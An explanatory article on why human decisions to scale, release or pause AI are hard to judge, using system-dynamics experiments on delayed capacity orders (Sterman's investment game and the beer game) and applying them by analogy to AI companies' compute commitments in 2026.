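# Human oversight of AI deployment decisions under delayed and nonlinear feedback

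## Why are decisions to scale, release or pause AI hard to judge by their results?

Human oversight of AI deployment means people deciding how much computing capacity to build for AI, when to release a new model and when to stop. A model is a trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot. Capacity means the specialised chips used to train and run models, along with the data centres and electricity those chips need. These decisions are hard to judge by their results when effects arrive months or years late, or are out of proportion to the size of the step that caused them. Psychologists and management researchers have studied decisions of this kind for decades, mainly by putting people in charge of simulated factories, towns and forest fires. Few of their experiments involved AI, so most of their findings apply to AI companies and governments only by analogy.

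### The three decisions

Executives at AI companies, and at the cloud companies that rent computing to them, decide how much capacity to order. They commit money well before the chips are in use, based on a forecast of what users will want by then. Governments influence these orders through export rules, subsidies, and permits for buildings and power lines.

An AI company's leaders also decide when to release a model, normally after staff have tested it for dangerous abilities and ordinary faults. The company can release the model to everyone at once or use staged release, giving it to larger and larger groups and deciding before each expansion whether to go ahead.

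A pause can mean that a company temporarily stops training a model, letting its own staff use it, or offering it to the public. A company that halts a release may keep using the model internally, and one that halts training still runs the models it has already released. Companies can pause voluntarily, or governments can force them to, as the United States government did in 2026.

Each of these decisions affects the others. The computing capacity a company ordered last year limits how many people can use this year's model. A popular release uses up that capacity and gives the company a reason to order more. Pausing a release leaves the company paying for chips that earn nothing, which makes the next pause harder to propose.

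### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as installed chips or users. A flow is the rate at which a stock rises or falls, such as the number of chips delivered each month. A company that halves its monthly deliveries still ends the month with more chips than it had, as long as it retires fewer than it receives. The same arithmetic applies to a bathtub with the tap and the drain both open, and people often get it wrong. *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001), an overview for managers by a leading researcher at MIT, reports a test in which graduate students at an elite business school saw graphs of the water entering and leaving a tub and had to draw the amount inside. Their average score was 46%. The same confusion would lead someone to expect that halting new sign-ups will stop the harm a model does, even though everyone who already has access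 keeps using it.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects through which one decision changes the conditions for the next. Some loops reinforce themselves. For example, more users bring more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the service faster and attract more users. Others correct themselves, as when more users crowd the servers, answers slow down, and some users leave.

A delay is the time between an action and its full effect, or between an effect and the report of it. A data centre takes a long time to build, and a person who acts on bad advice from a chatbot may complain weeks later or never. The supply line is everything people have ordered or set in motion that has not yet arrived or taken effect, such as chips under contract but not yet installed. A company that counts only its installed chips will see a shortage and order again, although the first order would have filled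 the gap.

A nonlinear effect is one that is not proportional to its cause. For example, in the simplest textbook model of a queue, a server's average response time equals the time a request takes on an idle server divided by the share of capacity that is unused. A response therefore takes twice as long as on an idle server at 50% load, ten times as long at 90% and twenty times as long at 95%. Adding five points of load increases the response time by about a tenth at 50% load but doubles it at 90%.

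Sterman distinguishes two kinds of complexity. A problem has combinatorial complexity when it has an enormous number of possible answers, as in scheduling an airline's crews. Dividing a fixed number of chips among thousands of computing jobs is a problem of this kind, and computers handle it well. Dynamic complexity comes from parts that affect one another over time, and it can arise in a system with very few parts. Deciding how many chips to order for two years from now is a dynamic problem.

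### How results mislead

People identify causes by their closeness to the effect in time and place, by what changed just beforehand, and by similarity between cause and effect. Drawing on experiments about how people explain events, Sterman adds that they tend to assume a single cause and often stop searching at the first sufficient one. He also reports that researchers who mapped the reasoning of political leaders found virtually no feedback loops in it. The leaders thought about particular decisions and their likely consequences, but hardly considered how those consequences would affect the next decision.

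A simple model of how a product spreads by word of mouth, which Sterman uses as a teaching example, makes the danger concrete. Let *N* be the number of people who might ever use the product, *A* the number who use it now, and *k* the number of contacts a person has each month multiplied by the chance that a contact with a user wins a new one. Then

new users per month = *k* × *A* × (*N* − *A*) / *N*.

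Suppose an AI assistant could reach 100 million people and *k* is 0.5. At 10 million users it gains 4.5 million a month. The gain peaks at 12.5 million a month at 50 million users, then falls back to 4.5 million at 90 million, so the same monthly figure appears both early and late in the assistant's growth. If the company adds a strict safety filter in the peak month, growth slows straight afterwards and the filter appears to be the cause. But the formula does not include a filter, and growth would have slowed anyway. These numbers are only an illustration, because real AI products also lose users and gain them through advertising, but the temptation to blame the latest change for a slowdown remains.

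Delays also make results hard to judge because delays with different causes look the same to the person waiting. If a company tightens a filter and complaints do not fall for a month, the engineers may not have switched it on everywhere yet, the filter may be working while users take time to change their habits, or the complaints may concern conversations from before the change. A manager who mistakes the delay for a weak filter will tighten it again, and the two changes together will overcorrect.

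Delayed results can also make a bad decision look good. Sterman writes that in systems with long delays, the most effective policies often make things worse before they make them better, while weak ones often bring a temporary improvement. He cites Rogelio Oliva's study of a large commercial bank. When work piled up, staff spent less time with each customer, and the shortcuts gradually became normal practice. Managers often mistake shorter meetings for higher productivity and cut staff in response, which makes the next busy period worse. At the bank, quality eroded steadily and revenue fell. By analogy, a company that shortens its safety testing benefits immediately because the model ships sooner, but it sees any resulting harm later or not at all. A manager who insists on longer tests visibly delays the product, while any accident the tests prevent goes unrecorded.

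Even a long run of good results is weak evidence of safety when serious accidents are rare. If each of ten releases carries a 5% chance of a serious accident, all ten will pass without one about 60% of the time. The company's executives would then have reason to think their testing was adequate.

People would learn to correct some of these mistakes if the decisions recurred quickly enough. Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* gives the example of a teenager learning to drink alcohol. New drinkers overshoot because they ignore their supply line, the drinks they have swallowed but do not yet feel. Most learn, because they feel the effects within hours and find them hard to forget. Markets rarely offer such conditions. Competitors hold parts of the supply line that no single firm can see, and learning may take longer than a manager stays in the job.

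Companies also take longer to improve complex processes with long cycles. A 1988 study that Sterman cites measured how long firms took to halve the defects in a process. Simple processes with short cycles took as little as a few months, while complex ones such as product development took several years or more. An AI company that replaces its models faster than that will often learn lessons about a model only after withdrawing it.

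### Where the research comes from

The psychologist Ward Edwards used the term "dynamic decision making" in 1962 for decisions that come in a sequence. According to Dörner and Funke's *Complex Problem Solving* (2017), he stressed that a situation may change while the decision maker is still gathering information about it, either because of earlier decisions or independently of them. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer and his colleague Robert Allard later listed four features of such tasks, repeated in Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done*: they require a series of decisions, the decisions depend on one another, the situation changes both by itself and because of the decisions, and the person must decide in real time. AI deployment clearly has the first three features. It has the fourth in a slower form, since a board has weeks to decide but cannot stop competitors or users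 from acting in the meantime.

The engineer Jay Forrester, who joined MIT's management school in 1956, developed the method. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a cycle of about three years, which did not match the business cycle. Forrester worked through the plants' hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that they could produce the swings without any outside shock. He and his students moved the calculations to computers, and he published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. This work grew into the field of system dynamics, which models organisations as stocks and flows joined by feedback loops and delays. Its central idea is that a system's structure produces its behaviour, so different people in the same position tend to make the same mistakes.

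In the 1970s, the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues in Germany began building "microworlds", computer simulations that a person runs for a few hours. Dörner and Funke describe their best-known study, in which students acted as mayor of Lohhausen, a small simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, where ten years in office passed in ten hours. The ability to stay calm and the ability to switch between analysing details and seeing the whole predicted who governed well, but intelligence test scores did not. Dörner also observed that people overwhelmed by such a system reflect less, act faster, take more risks, break more rules and test their own assumptions less. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) reports further simulations of ecological and economic systems and of a developing country.

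Brehmer's microworld simulated a forest fire. The player, as fire chief, sends units across a map, and the fire spreads while they travel. Players quickly learned to respond fast and in force, because they could watch the units move. They had far more trouble when orders took effect late or units reported late, since they had to infer those delays. They also adjusted the number of units poorly to each fire's needs. In an experiment with ten students, Brehmer and Nählinder found that players sent an average of 3.2 units to fires that needed one and 4.2 to fires that needed four. Dörner and Brehmer (1993), in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*, presented such simulations as a middle way between the narrowness of laboratory tests and the lack of control in field studies.

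System dynamics researchers had only recently begun running experiments when Diehl wrote *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989). That same year, after an experiment in which people ordered factory equipment that arrived late, Sterman proposed the field's main hypothesis, the "misperception of feedback": people act as if delays, loops and nonlinear effects were absent or weak. Paich and Sterman's *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (1992) divides the hypothesis into three parts. People ignore the loops that cause side effects, fail to appreciate delays both between action and response and in the reporting of information, and are insensitive to nonlinear effects that change which loop matters most as a system develops. Sterman describes such decisions as "open-loop" because people react to changes in their surroundings without seeing that their own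 last decision helped cause them.

This claim is about how people picture a system, not only about how hard the task is. Paich and Sterman drew a testable prediction from it: people should fall further below the best achievable result as the feedback loops in a task grow stronger. They also acknowledged that the poor scores in earlier studies might have other explanations. Many of those studies had never varied the strength of the loops, most had no market to penalize bad decisions, and many tested people only once, without practice or relevant training. That last weakness may matter less for AI, because Paich and Sterman allow that real life may resemble the first attempt at a game more than the last, and a company releasing a new kind of model has no earlier release of that kind to learn from.

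Most of the evidence still comes from simulated tasks without AI. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 experiments and nine case studies on what people learn by building or using such models, and found little field evidence that the models improve real decisions. Dörner and Funke, who have spent their careers on these simulations, warn that putting a task on a computer does not make it resemble the real world, and they ask what small problems can teach about large ones. Real decisions about AI could be easier or harder than the simulated tasks. An AI company's executives have advisers, forecasts and weeks to think, unlike a student in an experiment. But the student's task has fixed rules and usually ends with a score, while people deciding whether to release a model must work out for themselves what a good result would be.

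## What do people do when the capacity they order arrives late?

People who order capacity that arrives late tend to order far too much, then stop ordering for too long. Sterman found this in a simulated industry where delivery took time and almost nothing else was uncertain. Participants ordered machinery in one experiment and beer in another, so the results apply to orders for AI chips only by analogy.

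### One change in demand

Each participant ran the part of an economy that makes machinery. Other industries, which Sterman called the goods sector, bought machines from it, and it also had to order machines from itself to replace worn-out ones and to expand. Each period of the game represented two years, and in each one the participant decided how many units of capacity to order. An order normally arrived one period later, but took longer when the machinery industry could not fill all its orders. A tenth of capacity wore out every period.

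The score was the average gap between what the industry could produce and what it needed to produce. Surpluses and shortages counted equally, and a lower score was better. The screen always showed every quantity, and participants could call up a graph of the game so far whenever they liked. Before they began, Sterman explained the rules, the scoring and that orders for machinery add to the demand for machinery. He answered questions during play and set no time limit. The goods sector's future orders were the only thing participants did not know.

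The 49 participants were well prepared. Some were MIT management and engineering students, many of whom had studied economics or control theory extensively. Others were scientists and economists from several countries, or business executives with experience of investment decisions, including company presidents.

The game ran for 36 periods. At the start, the goods sector ordered 450 units a period and the industry needed another 50 to replace worn-out capacity, which together matched its capacity of 500. In the third period the goods sector raised its orders to 500 without warning and kept them there, increasing total demand by a tenth. The industry now needed a capacity of about 556 units to supply 500 and replace a tenth of itself each period, so participants had to add about 56 units and maintain them.

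The best possible response is to order quickly, let capacity rise to 630 units for long enough to clear the backlog, and then let it fall. This restores balance five periods after the change and scores 19. Participants scored 591 on average, and their capacity first peaked at an average of 2,232. Only four of the 49 regained balance before the game ended. Excluding one participant who scored 8,229, the mean score is still 432 and the mean peak 1,703. The best participant scored 78, about four times the optimum.

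Sterman describes one typical game. When demand rose, the participant ordered 150 units, then kept increasing the orders to 500 a period by year 10. The industry could not keep up, so unfilled orders accumulated until it needed to produce 1,590 units in year 12. Between years 14 and 16, capacity overtook demand, the backlog cleared, and the need for production collapsed. The participant had already started cutting orders, but earlier ones kept arriving and pushed capacity above 1,600. Orders then fell to zero, and capacity depreciated for the next 24 years until it was too low again and a second cycle began.

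### The ordering rule

The games looked alike, so Sterman suspected that participants were following similar habits. He described these habits with a simple rule in which a person orders enough to do three things: replace what wears out, close the gap between desired and actual capacity, and keep the right amount on order. As a formula,

orders = replacement + *a* × (desired capacity − actual capacity) + *b* × (desired supply line − actual supply line).

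Orders cannot fall below zero. The weight *a* measures how much of the capacity gap a person tries to close each period, and *b* measures how strongly the person responds to the supply line. The desired supply line equals replacement per period multiplied by the delivery time. For example, an industry that loses 50 units a period and waits two periods for delivery needs 100 units on order to keep its capacity constant.

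To see why the last term matters, suppose a manager has 500 units and wants 600, delivery takes three periods, and nothing wears out. Each period, one version of the manager orders the full difference between 600 and the units on hand, while the other first subtracts what is already on order.

| Period | Stock, counting only what has arrived | Order | Stock, counting the supply line | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
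| 1 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 500 | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 5 | 700 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 6 | 800 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

The manager who looks only at the visible gap orders the same 100 units three times and ends with 800, while the one who counts the supply line orders them once and ends with 600. A third manager, who also ignores the supply line but orders only half the visible gap each period, ends with 675. Ignoring the supply line therefore leads to the most over-ordering when a person also reacts strongly to shortages.

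Sterman estimated both weights for each participant from the orders they placed. The rule accounted for 85% of the variation in orders across the whole sample. The average weight was 0.55 on the capacity gap and 0.40 on the supply line. The supply-line average is misleading because a few people had very large weights, up to 4.44. In 27 of the 49 games, the estimated supply-line weight was zero or not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sterman concluded that most participants ignored the supply line, although it was on the screen throughout.

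Participants who reacted more strongly to the capacity gap and less strongly to the supply line had substantially worse scores. The weights they gave to these two quantities together explained 43% of the variation in the logarithm of the score. About a fifth of the participants had weights that produce chaotic swings when a computer applies the rule indefinitely, so that capacity never settles into a steady level or a repeating cycle.

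The rule predicts single orders much better than whole games. When Sterman simulated each participant's rule from beginning to end, the simulated scores were about right on average but explained only about a fifth of the differences between people's scores. The rule is therefore good evidence of a common habit but much weaker evidence of how badly any one person will do.

### When orders create their own demand

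The same rule works well in a simpler setting. Sterman ran a simulation with the average weights, 0.55 and 0.40, and got large swings like those of his participants. He then removed the link between the participant's orders and total demand, and held the delivery time constant. With the same weights, capacity adjusted quickly to the rise in demand without swinging.

Cutting the link puts the decision maker in the position of a small firm, whose orders are too small to affect demand or delivery times. If such a firm sees a shortage, ordering more will close the gap. Sterman therefore calls the rule locally rational. It needs little information, corrects errors over time, and suits most situations where someone has to keep a stock near a target.

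In the experiment, the participant's own orders added to demand. Suppose the goods sector's demand rises by 50 to 500 units, the industry can make 500, and the participant orders another 150 for the industry itself. The industry now needs to produce 650 units, so the participant sees a shortage of 150, although outside demand has risen by only 50. Ordering more to close the gap widens it at first, because the new machines add capacity only once the industry has built them.

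The extra orders also slow delivery. In the model, delivery takes one period divided by the fraction of orders the industry can fill, so an industry that can fill half its orders takes two periods to deliver. At the worst point of the average participant's game, the industry could meet only 48% of demand, compared with 62% under the best policy. Participants partly caused the delays they were trying to overcome. Many were surprised not to receive everything they had ordered, and confused that ordering more seemed to make the shortage worse. They were surprised again when the need for production dropped suddenly just as they seemed to have caught up.

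The same oversight explains why so many participants went through a second cycle. In one game, capacity had fallen to 570 units by year 58 after a long surplus, and the participant sensibly ordered 60 units to cover the coming wear. Capacity looked sufficient because outside demand was 500. But the order raised total demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and the shortage started the cycle again. The participant had aimed to match the demand visible at the time, which did not include the replacement orders the industry would always need.

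Sterman compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act sensibly ruin a resource they share. A single firm is right to assume that its own orders won't affect the market, but when many firms assume this at once, their combined orders change the market for all of them.

### The beer game

The investment experiment had one player, no competitors and an abstract industry. Sterman wanted to know whether people would make the same mistakes with several players and less information. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper later published in a management journal in 1989, reports results from the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that MIT had used in teaching for nearly three decades.

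Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, each player orders from the next one up, and the factory brews the beer. Orders and shipments take time to pass between players, so beer arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it, or three weeks for the factory, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a player pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case owed to a customer. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

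Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Players were told to expect 50 weeks, but Sterman stopped the game after about 36 so that nobody would change strategy near the end. He collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11, with 44 players, whose written records contained no serious errors. Records of the games with the highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the players in the sample probably did better than players overall.

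The average team spent $2,028, compared with $204 for Sterman's benchmark, which was his ordering rule with the settings that gave the lowest cost. Orders and stocks rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks, although customer demand had changed only once. The swings also grew up the chain. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but on average retailers' orders peaked at 15, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. This growth in order variability from customers back to producers is called the bullwhip effect. Researchers now also use the game to test AI agents, whose orders can vary between runs even when demand and stock do not, according to *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026).

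Sterman fitted the ordering rule again to estimate what share of the supply line, the cases already on order, each player counted. The average was 34%, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. In the earlier example, a manager who wants 600 units and counts a third of the supply line ends up with about 710.

Two factories show the difference. One player counted none of the supply line and ordered about two-thirds of the shortage every week. Because beer took three weeks to arrive, the player had ordered most of the missing stock three times before the first delivery came. Orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69. The other player counted the whole supply line and tried to correct about a third of the shortage each week. The surge in orders from the distributor was even larger here, but the player cut production before the backlog peaked because enough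 beer was already on its way. This factory's orders varied less than the distributor's.

After each game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases and then fell to between zero and 12. Many blamed their results on erratic customers and said that better forecasts would have helped. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings, which Sterman takes as a sign of open-loop thinking. However, the drawings are weak evidence of this for players further up the chain. The only orders they saw did rise and fall, and they could not know that customer demand was steady, so their mistake was reasonable.

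### Distrust of partners

The beer game leaves open several other explanations for the bullwhip effect. Firms that understand their supply chain perfectly can still create it by ordering in large batches, inflating orders during shortages, buying early to get a discount, or adjusting forecasts to each change in sales. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed these causes and told all players how likely each level of customer demand was, but the effect persisted.

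A player might also order extra because they don't trust the other players to order sensibly. Croson, Donohue and colleagues call this coordination risk in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014). Sterman was one of the researchers, so the study is not an independent check on his earlier work, but the team designed it to fairly test whether distrust explained the results.

The game was designed to be as easy as possible. Customers bought four cases every week, and everyone knew this and had passed a quiz on it. The chain started in balance with no stock, so players could achieve the best result by ordering four cases a week throughout. Nearly all of the 160 participants were undergraduates, and 40 played under each of four conditions. The table gives the median standard deviation of their orders and the median share of the supply line they took into account when ordering.

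| Condition | Spread of orders (cases) | Share of supply line counted |
|---|---|---|
| Known, constant demand only | 15.7 | 0.08 |
| Best ordering rule also announced to everyone | 5.4 | 0.10 |
| Rule announced, and the three partners automated to follow it | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| Known, constant demand, starting with 12 cases in stock | 3.8 | 0.24 |

With known, constant demand alone, none of the ten teams kept its orders close to four cases. Almost three-quarters of the players ordered a different amount before anything in the game gave them a reason to, usually in the first week and usually more than four. Some said in a questionnaire that they knew four was the best order but did not expect their teammates to know it, so they wanted spare stock.

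Telling everyone the best rule cut the spread of orders by about two-thirds. Automating the partners also helped. Players with automated partners all received steady orders, which only retailers did in the other conditions, so the fair comparison is with those retailers. The spread was 1.7 with automated partners, 3.9 for retailers who knew only the demand, and 2.5 for retailers who also knew the rule. The difference between 1.7 and 2.5 could be due to chance.

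Distrust therefore explains a large part of the swings, but not why people mostly ignored the supply line. Players were told in the announced rule to add outstanding orders to their stock before deciding, yet they still counted only about a tenth of those orders. Guaranteeing how their partners would behave, so that players didn't have to guess, made no statistically significant difference to the share they counted either. Even in that condition, 69% of players departed from ordering four cases before anything had changed.

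The share of 0.14 for players with automated partners should be treated with some caution. Nine of the 40 ordered four cases every week, so the share of the supply line they counted can't be estimated. The figure covers only players who made mistakes, and the individual estimates are imprecise because so little changed during the game. Still, almost all of them were clearly below 1.

Players seem to have done better mainly because they reacted less to shortages. With known demand alone, the typical player ordered 47% of any shortage each week, compared with 24% to 28% in the other conditions, although the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. Croson and colleagues compare this to driving, where someone following too closely has to brake hard whenever the car ahead slows, while a driver with more room can ease off the accelerator. Starting with 12 cases gave players a similar margin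 and reduced the median team cost from $9,151 to $1,890, even though the extra stock cost money to hold. The result depends on the game's prices, since a shortage cost twice as much as a surplus.

### When a poor score is evidence of bias

A poor score is evidence of bias only if participants could have done better with the information they had. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many researchers neglect this condition. To attribute a loss to bias, they say, an experimenter must give participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to identify the best decision. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes, the scoring rule, and enough about the probabilities to form sound expectations.

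Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast may have made the right decision even if the day turns out dry, and an experimenter who marks it wrong is measuring luck. When people have the necessary information, researchers can investigate why they still decide badly. People may start with mistaken beliefs, misread the information, draw the wrong conclusions from it, or choose badly given what they believe. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of people making decisions using AI predictions. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

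Sterman's investment experiment meets most of this standard. Participants knew what they could order, how the score worked and how the industry responded, and they could see its complete state at every step. Sterman admits that the best sequence of orders is too difficult for a person to calculate, but the standard only requires that a perfect reasoner could work it out. However, Sterman did not tell participants how likely demand was to change, and the best score of 19 is based on demand staying at 500 after the rise. A perfect reasoner who feared another rise might have built more capacity and scored worse than 19 without making any mistake. The mean score was 31 times the optimum, and some unknown part of that ratio reflects reasonable caution.

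Caution cannot plausibly explain most of the excess ordering. Demand from the goods sector stayed at 500 for the rest of the game, while the average participant built up to more than 2,200 units of capacity. Many let capacity fall too low decades later, which a person worried about rising demand would try to avoid. Any forecast of demand should also account for machines already on order, because they will arrive whatever happens. The finding that people neglected the supply line is therefore more secure than the estimate of how much they lost.

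The beer game falls further short. Players did not know what customers would buy or how their partners would behave. The benchmark rule used only information that players had, but Sterman chose its settings by simulating the game with the actual customer demand, which no player could have known. Sterman also judged teams by their total costs, while players bet $1 each and the team with the lowest cost took the whole pot. A player who cares only about beating the other teams may have reason to gamble.

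The players with automated partners come closest to meeting the standard of Hullman and colleagues. They knew the demand, the costs, the best rule and exactly how their partners would behave. Most still failed to order the best amount every week, which is hard to explain without some error on their part, but their orders varied little. The evidence supports a real tendency to neglect what is on order, and suggests that this causes large losses mainly when something else amplifies it, such as a partner's reactions or demand created by a person's own orders.

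### Real firms

Sterman found similar patterns outside the laboratory. In United States production data from 1947 to 1987, output of materials varied by about 10% around its trend and output of consumer goods by about 6%, and the swings in materials came later. This matches the bullwhip effect, but batch orders, discounts and shortages could also produce the pattern, and national totals do not show how managers made their decisions.

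He also doubts that managers forget their own orders, and attributes the problem to competitors' orders, which the managers cannot see. He gives commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components as examples of markets with long delays and recurrent instability. By analogy, an AI company can count its own chips on order but cannot easily count those its rivals have ordered to serve the same customers.

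## Do companies ordering computing capacity for AI face the same problem?

AI companies face several of the same difficulties as Sterman's participants. Capacity arrives long after they order it, their own orders push up prices and lengthen queues, and no company can see all of its rivals' orders. The big difference is demand, which rose by a tenth in the experiment and then stayed flat, while demand for AI has multiplied within single years. The figures on delays, contracts and sales come from the AI industry itself, but comparing its executives with players in a game is still an analogy, because companies seldom publish the forecasts behind their orders.

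### How long capacity takes to arrive

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware analysis of the prospectus the company filed in October 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve.

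Getting electricity can take much longer. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. At the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, the builder Crusoe therefore chose to generate its own power. The gas turbines that utilities normally use had lead times of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought 29 smaller ones derived from jet engines. The three main makers of large turbines were hurt by a gas bubble in the early 2000s and did not plan to expand production much. Their caution protects them from another glut but lengthens the wait for everyone building data centres.

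Memory chips are also scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the price of the main type had risen perhaps five to seven times, though he did not know the exact figure. Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026) also reports that the consultancy IDC expects no relief before the end of 2027 and that the manufacturer SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last until 2030.

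A data centre can't run until its slowest part arrives, and the slowest part keeps changing. Altman said that memory, server assembly, data-centre space and "some random component" had each held OpenAI back at different times. If a company short of computing capacity orders more chips when it is waiting for a power line, it gets no extra capacity until the line is ready, and it pays for the chips before it can use them.

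### What the companies have promised to pay

Suppliers want long commitments before they build. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. By 30 September 2026 its purchases and leases together came to about $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, although some payments fall due as late as 2045. The five largest contracts with stated amounts show how much Anthropic could still change:

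| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
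| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |

OpenAI's plans have changed more. In November 2025 Altman defended spending commitments of $1.4 trillion. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Massively Cuts Spending Plan as Reality Closes in*. In December 2026 its commitments to the end of the decade stood at around $750 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. These totals may not cover the same contracts, but the plan changed by hundreds of billions of dollars in less time than it takes to build a data centre.

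OpenAI also met a target of 10 gigawatts of American capacity years before its 2029 deadline. The industry measures the size of data centres in gigawatts, each enough to supply about 750,000 homes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the total includes contracts signed in the previous 90 days. OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so most of the 10 gigawatts were probably contracted but not yet delivered. Over the same period, the company rejected an expansion in Texas, paused a project in the United Kingdom and dropped one in Norway.

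### How executives describe the risk

In the February interview, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He said a company that bought enough computing capacity for $1 trillion in revenue would go bankrupt if it earned $800 billion or if the growth came a year late. Anthropic therefore ordered less than the trend implied and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of not having "written down the spreadsheet".

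He was soon short of capacity. In May 2026 he said that Anthropic had "difficulties with compute" because it had planned for tenfold growth and instead grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Tenfold growth over a year is about 78% each quarter, whereas an 80-fold rate means revenue roughly tripled in three months. Anthropic rented a data centre from its rival Elon Musk to help fill the gap. It says in its prospectus that computing bought at short notice, as this was, typically costs more per unit.

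Fixed costs create the opposite risk. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but the company owes much of its infrastructure bill regardless of usage, so slower growth could leave it short of cash. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this among the main risks in the prospectus.

Amodei also described how profit can mislead. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is half as large as expected, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but three-quarters of its chips are free for research. If demand is higher than expected, profit rises and less computing is left for research. A loss can therefore come with a stronger model the following year, and a high profit can mean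 that managers ordered too little, so directors who judged capacity orders by annual profit would reward under-ordering.

### Loops among buyers and suppliers

Computing capacity creates some of its own demand, because a company with more chips can train better models and answer users faster. The effect is fast, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Capacity also depends on sales. Amodei pointed out that a company that used all its computing for training would earn nothing, and could not raise money or sign next year's contracts.

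Money also circulates between suppliers and buyers. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and resell its models. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia expects AI labs it supports financially to make up about a quarter of its business next year. These links help everyone order more while sales grow. The International Monetary Fund fears that if sales disappoint, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will never arrive, all at once.

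Nobody can see the whole supply line, and 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) reports a problem this causes, which Altman described in November 2026. When the industry had essentially one AI chip supplier, companies planning production could ask labs such as OpenAI how much they expected to need. Now, in Altman's view, several chipmakers each assume that OpenAI and Anthropic will buy most of their output and negotiate with their own suppliers on that basis, so the same demand is counted more than once. If the labs will buy ten gigawatts of chips and three chipmakers each expect to sell seven, the chipmakers will together reserve memory and factory time for 21, and the memory makers will see more than twice the real demand.

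This is similar to the beer game, where factories, at the far end of the chain, saw the largest swings. But the distortion in the game came from players' orders, while Altman was describing suppliers' forecasts. The mechanism he described is plausible, but he gave no figures for how much demand suppliers have double-counted.

### Evidence of shortage and of overbuilding

Most of the direct evidence from 2026 points to a shortage. *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* (Tangermann) describes a memo in which OpenAI called computing "a product constraint", and cites reports that developers had delayed or cancelled roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States. In October Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded the computing it had available, and in November the chipmaker AMD said that demand was higher than supply.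 Some of these companies were selling shares or chips at the time, so they had a reason to stress demand. Memory prices are better evidence, because buyers paid the increases.

The evidence of overbuilding is mostly financial. By December 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the software and cloud company Oracle had together lost about $400 billion in market value since mid-October, a drop that Semafor linked to doubts about the pace of spending. In the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave lost $709 million and, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, paid $846 million in interest. These figures don't show that any capacity is idle, because share prices reflect investors' expectations and a company can lose money while all its chips are in use.

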